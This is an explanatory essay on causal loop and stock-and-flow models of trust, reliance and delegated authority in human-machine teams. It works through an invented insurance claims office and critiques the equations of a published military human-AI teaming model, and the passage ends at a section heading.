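# Feedback loops between trust, performance and delegated authority in human-machine teams

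## Causal loop diagrams and the variables of a human-machine team

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that share a task, such as pilots and autopilots, or insurance clerks and the AI systems that assess claims with them. The division of work in these teams rarely stays fixed. Good results tend to make people trust the machine more, and people who trust it tend to check it less and let it decide more, which changes the next results. This is a feedback loop, a chain of cause and effect that returns to its starting point. Automation researchers have borrowed from system dynamics, a method for modelling how quantities affect one another over time, to describe such loops.

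Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system in which seven AI agents process claims for spoiled food and a person makes the final payout decision. The example used from here on is a simpler, invented insurance office, where one clerk and one AI system handle 100 claims a day. The AI proposes a payout for each claim and gets 5 of the 100 wrong. The clerk chooses how many proposals to check, and a manager decides what the AI may do alone.

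### Arrows and signs

A causal loop diagram consists of variables, which can rise or fall, and arrows from causes to their effects. Each arrow has a sign, called its link polarity. A plus means the effect moves the same way as the cause, and a minus means it moves the opposite way. In the claims office, more trust leads to less checking (minus). More checking turns up more of the AI's errors (plus). Each error the clerk finds lowers trust (minus).

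These three arrows form a loop. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's defence department, gives the usual rule for classifying loops by the number of minus signs. A loop with an even number, including zero, is reinforcing and amplifies a change, while one with an odd number is balancing and counteracts it. The clerk's loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing.

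Counting negative links is quick, but one mislabelled arrow gives the wrong answer. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recommends tracing a small change around the whole loop instead. Suppose the clerk checks 60 randomly chosen claims a day and catches every error in them, about 3 a day. After a week with few errors, the clerk trusts the AI a little more, checks only 20 claims a day and finds about 1 error. The AI looks better even though its error rate has not changed, so trust rises again and checking falls further.

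The same loop can also reduce trust. A clerk who has just had an embarrassing case checks all 100 claims, finds all 5 errors and trusts the AI less. System dynamics writers often call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative", but the words refer only to the loops' signs. A positive loop can raise trust above what the machine's performance justifies, or lower it until a useful machine goes unused.

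The loop assumes that the clerk reacts to the number of errors found and ignores how many claims were checked. A clerk who divided errors found by claims checked would get 5% every time, and their trust would not change. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on trust and reliance, describes a similar pattern, in which operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur.

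The errors that the clerk misses affect trust through another loop. More trust means less checking (minus). Less checking lets more wrong payments out, so the arrow from checking to wrong payments is also a minus. Wrong payments bring complaints (plus), and complaints lower trust (minus). The three minuses make this a balancing loop. When the clerk goes from 60 checks a day to 20, wrong payments rise from 2 a day to 4. Some weeks later complaints double, trust falls and the clerk goes back to checking more. A model by the researcher Clare, included in Wang and Kosowski's review, contains a loop of this kind. An operator who trusts the automation more steps in less often. The model assumes that stepping in helps, so results get worse and the operator's trust drops.

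Both loops run at once in the claims office, and they share the arrow from trust to checking. The signs in the diagram do not give the sizes of effects, so they cannot settle which loop prevails. That depends on loop gain, which is the size of a change when it returns to the variable where it began, as a multiple of the original change. If trust rises by 4 points and one trip round the reinforcing loop adds 2 more, the gain is 0.5. The next trip adds 1, the one after that adds 0.5, and the total rise approaches 8 points. With a gain above 1, each trip adds more than the last, and trust climbs until something else stops it. This arithmetic is easy to do by hand for a single loop. When several loops interact, Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, considers it generally impossible to work out the behaviour by intuition and uses computer simulation instead.

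Some arrows in a causal loop diagram seem to need both a plus and a minus sign. When a storm adds to the backlog of claims, for example, the clerk gets busier and works faster up to a point, but slower beyond it. Sterman advises looking for two causal paths and drawing each of them, and Wang and Kosowski treat workload this way. On one path, a larger backlog raises workload, which raises the processing rate and shrinks the backlog. This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. On the other path, the higher workload lowers the processing rate and the backlog grows further. This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. An office can therefore recover from a small rise in claims but fall further and further behind after a large one.

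An arrow must also stand for a cause. In Sterman's example, ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but banning ice cream would not reduce murders. Similarly, a survey showing that workers who trust AI use it more does not by itself justify an arrow from trust to use.

### Stocks, flows and delays

The backlog of claims is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time. Arriving claims add to it and decisions reduce it, and the rates of arrival and decision are its flows. Stocks can also be intangible. In *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, Forrester (2009) counts a person's reputation as a stock because good and bad actions change it gradually. Trust and skill are stocks in the same sense.

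Stocks complicate the meaning of a plus sign. Suppose 120 claims arrive each day and the office closes 100. If arrivals drop to 110, the backlog still grows, by 10 a day instead of 20. Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, points out that "moves in the same direction" is therefore false for an arrow from a flow to a stock, where a plus has to mean "adds to". Sterman's more precise wording covers both cases by saying that, with a plus, an increase in the cause raises the effect above what it would otherwise have been. Even able people find it hard to work out a stock from its flows. When Sterman and colleagues gave graduate students at an elite business school the flows into and out of a bathtub and asked for the water level, the average score was 46%.

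Many models move a stock towards a target with one equation:

change per unit time = (target − present level) / adjustment time

Wang and Kosowski give the equation for trust in this form, with the automation's perceived capability as the target. If the clerk's trust is 40 on a scale of 100, the AI's perceived capability is 80, and the adjustment time is 4 weeks, trust rises by (80 − 40) / 4 = 10 points in the first week, to 50. It rises by 7.5 in the second week and by about 5.6 in the third, to roughly 63. Each week closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The equation is itself a balancing loop, because higher trust narrows the gap, which makes the next change smaller. In a working team the target also moves, because the AI's perceived capability depends on its latest results.

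There is some evidence that trust behaves like this. Lee and See report a time-series analysis of people running a simulated plant, in which an equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. Trust had inertia, in that it fell gradually after a fault and took time to recover.

Delays make balancing loops oscillate. Suppose complaints about wrong payments reach the office six weeks late. A clerk who starts checking everything today will keep receiving complaints about last month's payments, and may conclude that checking is not enough and ask the manager to restrict the AI as well. By the time the complaints stop, the team has overcorrected. According to Sterman, people often ignore delays even when they know how long the delays are, and keep intervening well after they have done enough.

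### Five quantities that often pass for one

Everyday talk of "trusting the AI" runs together five variables that a diagram has to keep apart.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers, including those behind *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), define it as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Both definitions separate trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Reliance here is the share of the AI's proposals that the clerk uses or accepts. Delegated authority is what the AI may decide or do without prior human approval. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats the authority granted to an AI system as changeable over time for any of its functions.

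Actual performance is how many claims the team settles correctly, and how fast. Perceived performance is what the clerk and the manager believe about that. The team's performance can differ from the machine's. For example, with 60 checks a day, the AI still makes 5 errors, but only 2 reach customers. Calibration is how closely a person's belief about the machine's capability matches its actual capability, so it refers to the machine's performance, not the team's.

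Any two of the five can come apart.

| Pair | A case from the claims office |
|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | A storm triples the backlog, and the clerk accepts proposals while doubting them. |
| Trust and authority | The clerk trusts the AI fully, but company rules demand a signature on every payout. |
| Trust and actual performance | An update halves the AI's errors; the clerk remembers last year and expects trouble. |
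| Trust and perceived performance | The clerk agrees that the AI did well on spoiled food, and does not trust it with burst pipes. |
| Reliance and authority | The AI may only propose, and the clerk accepts every proposal. |
| Reliance and actual performance | A new claim form confuses the AI, and the clerk accepts as many proposals as before. |
| Reliance and perceived performance | The clerk thinks the AI reads invoices badly but lets it, to free time for suspected fraud. |
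| Authority and actual performance | The AI improves for two years while its payout limit stays where the manager first set it. |
| Authority and perceived performance | The whole office rates the AI highly, but head office forbids it to refuse a claim. |
| Actual and perceived performance | Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so nobody notices overpayments. |

Software developers' use of AI tools shows the gap between trust and reliance on a large scale. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports rising use and falling trust in a survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily and another 17.7% weekly, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least a tenth of them use AI tools every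 week despite distrusting their accuracy.

Time pressure can raise reliance on advice even when the quality of the advice stays the same. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, 28 participants shifted their own estimates further towards the AI's when they were under time pressure. The average score for this shift rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a modest but statistically significant difference. Lee and See describe the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. The two findings are compatible because people in a hurry favour whichever course takes less effort, and accepting a suggestion already on the screen takes very little.

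People can also keep relying on a machine when it is wrong. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tended to follow the AI's recommendations even when they were incorrect. Those who faced higher stakes did so more, though this difference was only a trend.

A person may understandably distrust a machine that performs well. The National Academies committee notes that an AI system may act on a wider range of information than the person can see, so a sound decision can look like a mistake. The committee also notes that calibrating trust has limits. If the clerk and the AI are wrong about the same claims, knowing exactly when to trust the AI doesn't help the team, because the clerk has no better answer.

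### Approval in advance and veto afterwards

Delegated authority comes in degrees, and a machine that people can only stop has much more of it than one that must ask first. Wang and Kosowski use the term management by consent when the machine waits for the operator to approve each decision, and management by exception when it goes ahead unless the operator rejects the decision within a limited time.

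Too many approval requests can overwhelm an operator under consent. Under exception, an operator who trusts the machine too much may stop checking its decisions, which researchers call automation bias. If the clerk is on the phone for an hour, claims wait under consent, whereas the AI pays them under exception. But even under consent, a clerk who clicks through 100 approvals without reading them has in practice given the AI the authority to pay those claims.

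At Allianz, AI agents handle steps such as coverage checks and fraud detection on spoiled-food claims, and a person then approves the payout. In its German pet insurance, by contrast, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and cases the system is uncertain about go to human experts. A claim that the system misreads with high confidence would not reach an expert this way, so it would take a customer's complaint to reveal the error.

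### From appliance factories to automation

System dynamics began with a question about employment. Jay Forrester, an engineer who had worked on control mechanisms for radar antennae and gun mounts during the Second World War, joined MIT's management school in 1956. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, he recalls people from General Electric asking why their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half their staff. Forrester set up columns for inventories, employees and orders on a notebook page and applied the company's own decision rules week by week. Employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant, so the firm's ordinary hiring and inventory policies were enough to produce the instability. In *Fons et origo*, Lane (2022) judges Forrester's subsequent book, *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), to be the founding work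 of the field.

The method suited automation research because people who supervise machines already work in a loop of watching, stepping in and watching again. Lee and See described trust and reliance as a closed loop, in which operators seldom use a machine they distrust and so learn little that could change their minds. Gao and Clare each built a full simulation with stocks and flows. Gao simulated long periods of supervision with little to do, and Clare simulated one operator in charge of three unmanned vehicles on a search mission. Wang and Kosowski rebuilt both models and obtained similar outputs from the published inputs. In Clare's simulation, trust affects results by changing how many times the operator intervenes. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) makes delegated authority a separate variable, which a balancing loop lowers as the mission grows more uncertain.

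## A published model with five loops, and what its equations do

In October 2025 Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands and Kasper Cools of the Belgian Royal Military Academy published a system dynamics model of a person and an AI system planning a military operation together. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* names five feedback loops and prints six equations. A reader can trace only one complete loop through the printed equations, and it is not one of the five.

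### Six stocks and five loops

The model has six stocks, each with a starting value that appears to lie on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stock | Starting value | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Human expertise, H | 0.50 | α₁ × (feedback from the AI) − β₁ × C |
| AI competence, A | 0.40 | α₂ × (feedback from the human) − β₂ × σ |
| Shared situation awareness, S | 0.25 | γ₁ × (synchronisation) − γ₂ × (observation gap) |
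| Trust, T | 0.40 | δ₁ × PG − δ₂ × EQ |
| Delegated authority, U | 0.20 | k₁ × T + k₂ × S − k₃ × σ |
| Workload, C | 0.30 | θ₁ × TR − θ₂ × (1 − U) |

The Greek letters with subscripts and the three k's are constants that set the strength of each effect. The plain σ is environmental uncertainty, which is 0.35 in the paper's example. Shared situation awareness is how closely the human's and the AI's understanding of the mission match. TR is the rate at which new tasks arrive. PG compares the AI's competence with the human's, and EQ appears to stand for explanation quality. Maathuis and Cools give no formulas for PG, EQ or the feedback terms, and give values for only three of the constants, k₁ = 0.45, k₂ = 0.35 and k₃ = 0.25.

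The variable T is named "trust calibration", but in the equations it works as a level of trust, because a higher T always raises authority. Someone who correctly believes that an AI is poor has well-calibrated trust but should delegate little to it.

The paper describes the five loops in words, with R for reinforcing and B for balancing:

- R1, co-learning: better explanations from the AI speed up learning by both partners.
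- R2, trust and performance: an AI that exceeds expectations gains authority, which brings it more data and improves its performance further.
- B1, adjustable autonomy: the team lowers the AI's authority when the mission becomes more uncertain.
- B2, layered control: more authority for the AI means more supervision, which leads to accountability reviews and requests for explanations. In an accountability review, a named person must examine and answer for what the machine did.
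- B3, workload safety: when the operator's workload passes a threshold, a rule cuts the AI's authority and slows the arrival of tasks.

B3 is a safety brake in the strict sense because it cuts delegated authority once a warning measure crosses a set level. B1 works more gradually, slowing the growth of authority with every increase in uncertainty.

### The simulated planning hour

Maathuis and Cools try the model on one invented operation. An operator and an AI have an hour to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the expected military advantage. The model turns this judgement into a score, which must be positive for the plan to go ahead. At the start the operator is more expert than the AI, trust is cautious and the AI has little authority.

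For about 30 minutes, expertise, competence and shared awareness rise, and authority climbs slowly. The operator's workload stays below the overload threshold, and the score stays just above zero. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight loop can reduce the AI's authority, and authority is abruptly withdrawn. Military advantage in the model depends partly on authority, so it drops below zero, while the expected harm remains high. The score is positive for 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes, which fails the paper's legal test. The team would have to delay, change or abandon the plan.

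The paper treats this run as a sign that the model is effective, because authority falls under uncertainty, as military doctrine would suggest. This is weak evidence, since the modellers built that fall into the model. They had no human participants and did not compare the run with records of a real team. The paper also omits constants that the 44% figure depends on, so readers cannot tell how much the figure would change with different values.

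The order of events is the more interesting result. Trust falls first, and authority follows too late and too fast. Only the authority equation has all its values in print, so a reader can check by hand whether it can produce this pattern.

### The authority equation worked through

At the starting values, authority changes at this rate:

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = +0.18 per unit of time

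The contributions of shared awareness and the brake happen to cancel, leaving only that of trust. The paper does not give the unit of time. If it were a minute, and the rate stayed constant, authority would rise from 0.20 to its maximum of 1 in under five minutes. If the unit were the whole hour, authority would end at 0.38, which is closer to the cautious rise that Maathuis and Cools describe.

According to the paper, the oversight policy is that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. Raising uncertainty from 0.35 to 1 is the largest spike the scale allows:

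0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 × 1 = +0.0175

Authority still rises, but ten times more slowly. At these levels of trust and awareness, the brake alone cannot reduce authority when k₃ is 0.25. To reverse the rise, k₃ would have to be above 0.2675 with the largest spike in uncertainty, or above 0.76 at the example's own uncertainty of 0.35.

The policy also allows authority to rise "only as trust and situational awareness converge". But the equation adds the two, so either can make up for a lack of the other, whereas multiplying them would have made both necessary. With no shared awareness, for example, trust of 0.40 still raises authority by 0.0925 per unit of time.

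A collapse of trust does not produce the abrupt withdrawal either. If trust falls to zero while awareness stays at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, the rate of change is exactly zero, so authority stops rising but does not fall. If awareness has improved in the meantime, as it does in the first half of the simulated hour, authority keeps rising even with no trust. If trust and awareness both fell to zero, authority would drop by only 0.0875 per unit of time, about half the speed at which it first rose. Unless trust can become negative, this equation cannot produce the simulation's sudden loss of authority at the stated level of uncertainty. The cause may be the "autonomy clamp", which the paper mentions without giving a formula, or the threshold rule in B3.

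Authority also has no effect on its own rate of change. If trust, awareness and uncertainty stay the same, authority rises in a straight line until it reaches the top of the scale. In the usual equation for a stock that moves towards a target, the change slows as the gap closes.

Suppose the model also included reviews that remove authority in proportion to how much the AI has, at a rate of 0.30 × U. Authority would then settle at 0.60, where 0.30 × U equals 0.18. If uncertainty jumped to 1, that level would drop to 0.0175 / 0.30, or about 0.06. Higher uncertainty, which could not reverse the rise in authority on its own, would now remove nine tenths of the AI's authority because the reviews close a balancing loop.

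### Which of the five loops close

B1 isn't a loop in the printed equations, because uncertainty affects authority but nothing in the model affects uncertainty. A claims office would have a similar arrangement if it lowered its AI's payout limit during storms, since the limit has no effect on the weather. Engineers call this feedforward control. It can be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't correct itself if the response is too weak or too strong.

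Forrester thought that a model should generate the behaviour under study from within its boundary. Richardson, in *What Jay Didn't Tell Us*, recalls Forrester's criticism of world models that took population from a table of estimates. Those models could not show how better health or more food would change population. Maathuis and Cools suggest connecting uncertainty to a live feed of risk data in future versions. This would make the brake more timely but leave the loop open. The loop would close only if authority also affected uncertainty, for instance because an operator who makes fewer decisions learns less about the situation.

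Leaving something out of a model can be reasonable, and modellers can test the choice by adding what they left out. Critics of Forrester's model of urban decay objected that it had no suburbs. His group added a suburb, and Richardson reports that the conclusions held. The equivalent test here would be to let authority affect uncertainty and simulate the planning hour again.

The other balancing loops and R2 lack at least one arrow each:

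| Loop | What the printed equations include | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | Competence raises trust, if PG rises with competence, and trust raises authority. | Any effect of authority on data or competence |
| B2 | Authority changes workload. | Reviews, and any effect of reviews or workload on authority |
| B3 | Authority and the task rate change workload. | The threshold, and any effect of workload on authority or the task rate |

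The paper lists "oversight pressure and accountability delays" as elements of the model, but neither appears in an equation. Loop R1 could close through the feedback terms if a more competent AI teaches the operator more and a more expert operator teaches the AI more. The paper gives no formulas for those terms, so readers cannot confirm that the loop closes.

Maathuis and Cools wrote the model in Python, and the paper does not include the code. The program may well contain the links missing from the printed equations, since the simulation includes events that those equations do not explain. But a reader who rebuilt the model from the paper alone would get a system without most of the limiting feedback that the paper describes.

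### Two doubtful signs

EQ has a minus sign in the trust equation. Maathuis and Cools explain this term as a guard against relying on opaque or poorly justified recommendations. But if EQ is explanation quality, which they set at 0.75 in the example, better explanations lower trust, and an AI that explains nothing loses no trust through this term. The minus sign would make sense if EQ measured how far explanations fall short, in which case its value in the example would be 0.25.

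The choice affects the whole planning hour. If PG is AI competence minus human expertise, it starts at 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. With the printed sign, both terms of the trust equation are then negative, so trust falls from the start whatever the constants are. With a plus sign and a quality of 0.75, trust rises at the start if δ₂ is more than about 0.13 times δ₁.

The sign is always negative, although a clear explanation of good reasoning should make the operator trust the AI more. A minus sign may be defensible when a clear explanation exposes bad reasoning, because the operator is then right to trust the AI less.

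The workload equation has a similar problem. The paper describes 1 − U as the share of work the operator still does by hand, and the whole term as the relief from delegating, but the equation subtracts this share. As a result, the workload falls fastest when the operator does everything by hand (U = 0), and full delegation (U = 1) brings no relief. To match the description, the term would need a plus sign, so that more manual work raises the workload.

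The printed sign does fit loop B2, elsewhere in the paper, in which more authority for the AI increases the operator's supervisory load. More authority could plausibly both add to the operator's work and reduce it. Claims clerks who hand over routine cases have fewer to process but more AI decisions to monitor. Sterman advises drawing two such causal paths separately, which here would mean one term for the work handed over and another for supervision.

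The sign also determines whether B3 protects the operator. When the workload passes the threshold, the rule cuts the AI's authority. If supervision is the main burden, the operator then has less to supervise and the workload falls, as intended. If delegation mainly provides relief, the cut returns manual work to an overloaded operator. The workload rises further and triggers another cut, so this part of B3 becomes a reinforcing loop. Only the other part, in which fewer new tasks arrive, still reduces the workload.

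### The loop the paper does not name

The one complete loop in the printed equations runs from human expertise to trust, authority, workload and back to expertise. It depends on reading PG as AI competence minus human expertise, which is the most direct reading of the paper's description. (The account of R2 suggests another, in which PG compares the AI's performance with expectations. The loop disappears if human expertise plays no part in those expectations.)

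| Arrow | As printed | If delegation relieves the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise to trust | − | − |
| Trust to authority | + | + |
| Authority to workload | + | − |
| Workload to expertise | − | − |
| Type of loop | Reinforcing (two minuses) | Balancing (three minuses) |

With the printed signs, small differences between operators grow. An operator who falls slightly behind trusts the AI more by comparison and delegates more to it. Supervision then takes up more of the operator's capacity, which slows learning, and the operator falls further behind. An operator who starts slightly ahead gains more expertise and delegates less.

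If delegation instead reduces the operator's workload, the loop counteracts the initial change. Operators who gain expertise trust the AI less and take work back from it. The extra workload slows their learning, so the AI's relative standing improves and they start to delegate again.

Under the printed equations, this second team's stocks swing more and more widely, although the word "balancing" might suggest that they settle down. Each of the four stocks affects only the rate of change of the next, and the usual way to study such a ring is to look for solutions that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where t is time. If q is the product of the four link strengths, ignoring signs, the reinforcing version gives λ⁴ = q, which has a positive solution and so allows exponential growth. The balancing version gives λ⁴ = −q. Two of its four solutions describe oscillations that grow by a factor of e^(2π),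 or about 535, every cycle, whatever the strengths of the links. In practice the stocks would soon hit the ends of their scales.

The swings grow because the stocks respond one after another and nothing steadies each stock individually. A correction has to pass through trust, authority and workload before it reaches expertise, so it arrives at the wrong time. This delay has the same effect as the delayed complaints in the claims office.

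*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of theory on food webs and similar networks, describes a condition, called the secant criterion, under which such a ring is certain to settle. It applies to a balancing ring in which each stock also tends to return to its own resting level. The criterion sets a limit on the loop gain, which is the product of the link strengths divided by the product of the speeds at which the stocks return. A ring of four stocks is certain to settle if its gain is below 4, and if all four return at the same speed, it settles only if the gain is below 4. With three stocks, the limit is 8. A reinforcing ring of the same kind settles only if its gain is below 1.

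None of the four printed equations contains a tendency to return, so the ring cannot meet the criterion. If trust drifted back towards a usual level and unused skills faded towards a baseline, the balancing version could settle, depending on the numbers. The signs of the links alone cannot guarantee that it settles. *Sign Stability via Root Locus Analysis* (2015) shows that a ring of three or more stocks always becomes unstable if its links are strong enough, whatever their signs.

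### What a diagram can and cannot settle

These problems illustrate a general objection to causal loop diagrams, which George Richardson raised in a 1986 article and has repeated since. A diagram does not determine how a system will behave, because it usually does not show which variables are stocks. Richardson points out that every loop in a complete model contains at least one stock, so every loop has at least one arrow for which the "same direction or opposite direction" reading of the signs fails.

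In *What Jay Didn't Tell Us*, Richardson goes further and argues that stocks are the source of change over time. In a chain of variables without a stock, a constant input gives a constant output. With a stock in the chain, a constant inflow is enough to produce steady growth, as in the claims backlog.

Stocks can also make a loop behave differently from what its label, "reinforcing" or "balancing", suggests. Richardson's example is a company that hires salespeople with the money they bring in. More salespeople bring in more revenue, which pays for more salespeople, so a diagram would show a reinforcing loop. But the number of salespeople is a stock that adjusts towards what the company can afford, and this adjustment is a small balancing loop. When the sales force brings in too little to pay for itself, the small loop dominates and the number moves towards a goal. Reinforcing loops with several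 stocks can also oscillate.

He also makes a point that bears on the collapse in the planning hour. In a linear model, where every rate of change is a weighted sum of the stocks, the relative strength of the loops never changes. Such a model can still produce swings, but it cannot shift from a phase dominated by a growth loop to one dominated by a brake. That shift requires a nonlinear element, such as a threshold or a product of two stocks. The six printed equations are linear unless the terms given without formulas are nonlinear, and the threshold in B3 is described only in words.

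Martin Schaffernicht taught system dynamics to business students in Chile and found that they preferred the simple reading of the signs even after learning the correct one. In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, he adds that the diagrams cannot show an effect that builds up gradually. He concludes that only experienced modellers should use them and that teachers should not use them at all. This seems too strict as a general rule, since he also accepts that diagrams may help people explore their beliefs about causes.

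Some conclusions do follow from the signs of the loops alone. The biologist René Thomas proposed two rules for networks of genes that switch one another on and off, and mathematicians have since proved versions of both. According to *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009), a network can have several stable states only if it contains a reinforcing loop, and it can oscillate indefinitely only if it contains a balancing one. Suppose the same rules hold for human-machine teams, and that of two similar offices with the same AI, one settles permanently into heavy use and the other into near-total disuse. If the difference comes from the teams' own dynamics, those dynamics must include a reinforcing loop. But having a reinforcing loop does not guarantee such a split. Soulé notes in *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation* that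 the loop need not govern a network's behaviour, which depends on how strong the interactions are.

System dynamics researchers have long disagreed about how far to quantify their diagrams. Coyle (1999), in *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, asked what the wise limits of quantification are. That question applies to Maathuis and Cools, who set shared awareness at 0.25 without explaining how to measure it. At that value, the effects of awareness and uncertainty on authority cancel exactly, so even a small error in the value changes whether authority falls when trust disappears.

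*Maps and models in system dynamics* (Homer and Oliva, 2001), a reply to Coyle, argues that simulation nearly always adds value, even when the data are poor, because people can formally test a simulation but rarely a diagram. If the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, a simulation can still show which missing information matters most. *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva* (Coyle, 2001) finds a good deal of agreement between the two sides. The remaining dispute was largely about how much quantification adds.

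Clancy and Zaini argue in *Bridging the Divide* that causal loop diagrams share nearly all the defining features of simulation models, including feedback and accumulation, but that people work through a diagram with "mental equations" instead of written ones. The workload term shows why this difference matters. The description "the off-loading effect of autonomy" sounds unobjectionable, and the wrong sign is visible only in the written equation.

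A diagram is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about which causes matter, and a simulation can then turn it into predictions. Two decades after the exchange with Coyle, Homer suggested in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence* that diagrams and simulations both be graded by their evidence. The top grade, A, requires good evidence for the model's structure, a match with data on how the real system behaved over time, and a model that people can reliably test. A diagram can get a B at most, though Homer accepts that a simulation with too little evidence may be no more reliable than a well-developed diagram. By this standard the military model gets a B at best, because its structure draws on a literature review and it has no match with behavioural data.

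Homer and Oliva's point about missing information suggests a next step. Someone with the code could run the planning hour twice, assuming in one run that giving the AI more authority raises the operators' workload and in the other that it lowers it. If the results differ, the most useful experiment would be to give the AI more authority in some sessions than in others, keep the tasks the same, and measure how hard the operators have to work.

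## When trust raises performance and when it lowers it

Loop R2 in the military planning model is built on the assumption that an AI with more authority performs better, so the loop's sign never changes. In a working team, however, handing work to a machine improves results if the machine does that work better than the person would, and worsens them otherwise. The arrow from reliance to team performance therefore needs the "+/-" mark that Wang and Kosowski use for effects whose direction depends on circumstances. The other arrows in the loop usually keep their signs, so this one decides whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing.

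### A search with 24 robots

*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) analysed a simulated search and rescue exercise in which the automation needed a lot of help. Teams of two operators watched camera feeds from 24 robots moving through a building and marked on a map each victim they saw. Each team did three 25-minute trials, with 34 victims in new places each time. A path-planning algorithm steered the robots, but an operator could drive any robot by hand.

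Many operators said in interviews that they could not trust the planner, which sent robots back to places they had already searched and left others unexplored. Operators spent more time driving the robots by hand in later trials. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust, but they did not measure trust, and the operators may also have driven more because practice had made them better at it.

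The researchers grouped 144 trials by how often the operators took over, and set aside seven that fell into small clusters. Operators found the fewest victims in the trials with the fewest takeovers. Trials with the most takeovers went no better than those with a moderate number, although the operators reported more time pressure. This is a correlation, so less able operators may have both intervened less and found fewer victims. The statistical tests also treat repeated trials by the same people as independent.

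Gao and colleagues built a system dynamics model on these findings. In the model, an operator with more trust takes over less often (minus), and with fewer takeovers, the team finds victims more slowly (plus, since both fall). The operator compares this rate with the one they expected. A lower rate makes the planner seem less capable (plus), and trust gradually falls (plus). Because the loop has only one minus sign, it is balancing, like the similar loop in Clare's model.

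In the model, takeovers also become less useful once the operator's workload passes 70%. Gao and colleagues call this second loop balancing as well, but it becomes reinforcing if the operator is so overloaded that extra takeovers reduce the number of victims found. An operator who loses trust then takes over more robots, gets worse results and trusts the planner even less. The loop can therefore change from balancing to reinforcing in the middle of a mission.

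To reproduce the three groups of trials, the modellers changed only the operator's initial trust and the time that trust takes to adjust.

| Takeovers | Initial trust | Adjustment time | Variance in takeovers explained (R²) | Error in final number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 95% | 90 minutes | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 60% | 60 minutes | 0.81 | 1.7% |
| Many | 15% | 30 minutes | 0.41 | 2.3% |

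The small errors in the last column support the model less than they seem to, because the modellers chose the trust settings to fit the same data. The model reproduces the frequency of takeovers less well. In the group with few takeovers, the frequency hardly varied, so there was little for the model to explain.

The adjustment times are all longer than a 25-minute trial. If the planner's perceived capability stayed constant, trust would close only 24% of the gap between them during a trial in the first group, 34% in the second and 57% in the third. The balancing loop therefore has little time to correct the trust each group started with, which accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

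The model also keeps the operator's expectations fixed as fewer victims remain to be found. Once the team has found half the victims, the same search finds new ones about half as fast, so the simulated operator's trust falls even though the planner is no worse.

Deliberately changing people's trust gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare and colleagues gave three groups of participants different messages about an automated scheduler before having them supervise simulated vehicles. Among people who often played computer games, those primed to trust the scheduler less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. Clare's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), reports that a system dynamics model had accurately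 predicted the effect of the priming, which is a harder test than fitting old data. But according to The Psychologist, the priming made no significant difference to performance across all participants. The benefit appeared only among the gamers, who tended to trust the automation too much to begin with.

### The condition for a change of sign

A simple formula shows when the loop reinforces and when it balances. Let a be the machine's ability and h the person's, each as the share of cases it or they get right. Let r be reliance, the share of cases on which the team uses the machine's answer. If the person picks those cases without regard to who is better at them, the team's performance P is a weighted average:

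P = r × a + (1 − r) × h

Suppose that trust moves towards P, as it moved towards perceived capability in the claims office. A small rise in trust increases reliance by the slope of the curve that relates the two. Each unit of extra reliance changes performance by a − h, so the change that comes back to trust, as a multiple of the original, is:

loop gain = (slope of reliance in trust) × (a − h)

People normally rely more on a machine they trust more, so the slope is positive and the gain has the same sign as a − h. The loop is reinforcing if the machine is better than the person and balancing if the person is better. If they are equally good, changes in reliance do not affect performance, so the gain is zero.

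In the claims office, the AI gets 95% of claims right and the clerk catches every error in the claims they check, so a is 0.95 and h is 1. If reliance, r, is the share of claims that the clerk lets through unchecked, then with 60 checks a day r is 0.40 and P is 0.98, which matches the two wrong payments that reach customers. The gap a − h is −0.05, so the loop is balancing, as the count of minus signs for wrong payments and complaints also showed. If the clerk were tired and got only 90% of the checked claims right, the gap would be +0.05 and the same diagram would describe a reinforcing loop.

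### How strong the loop can get

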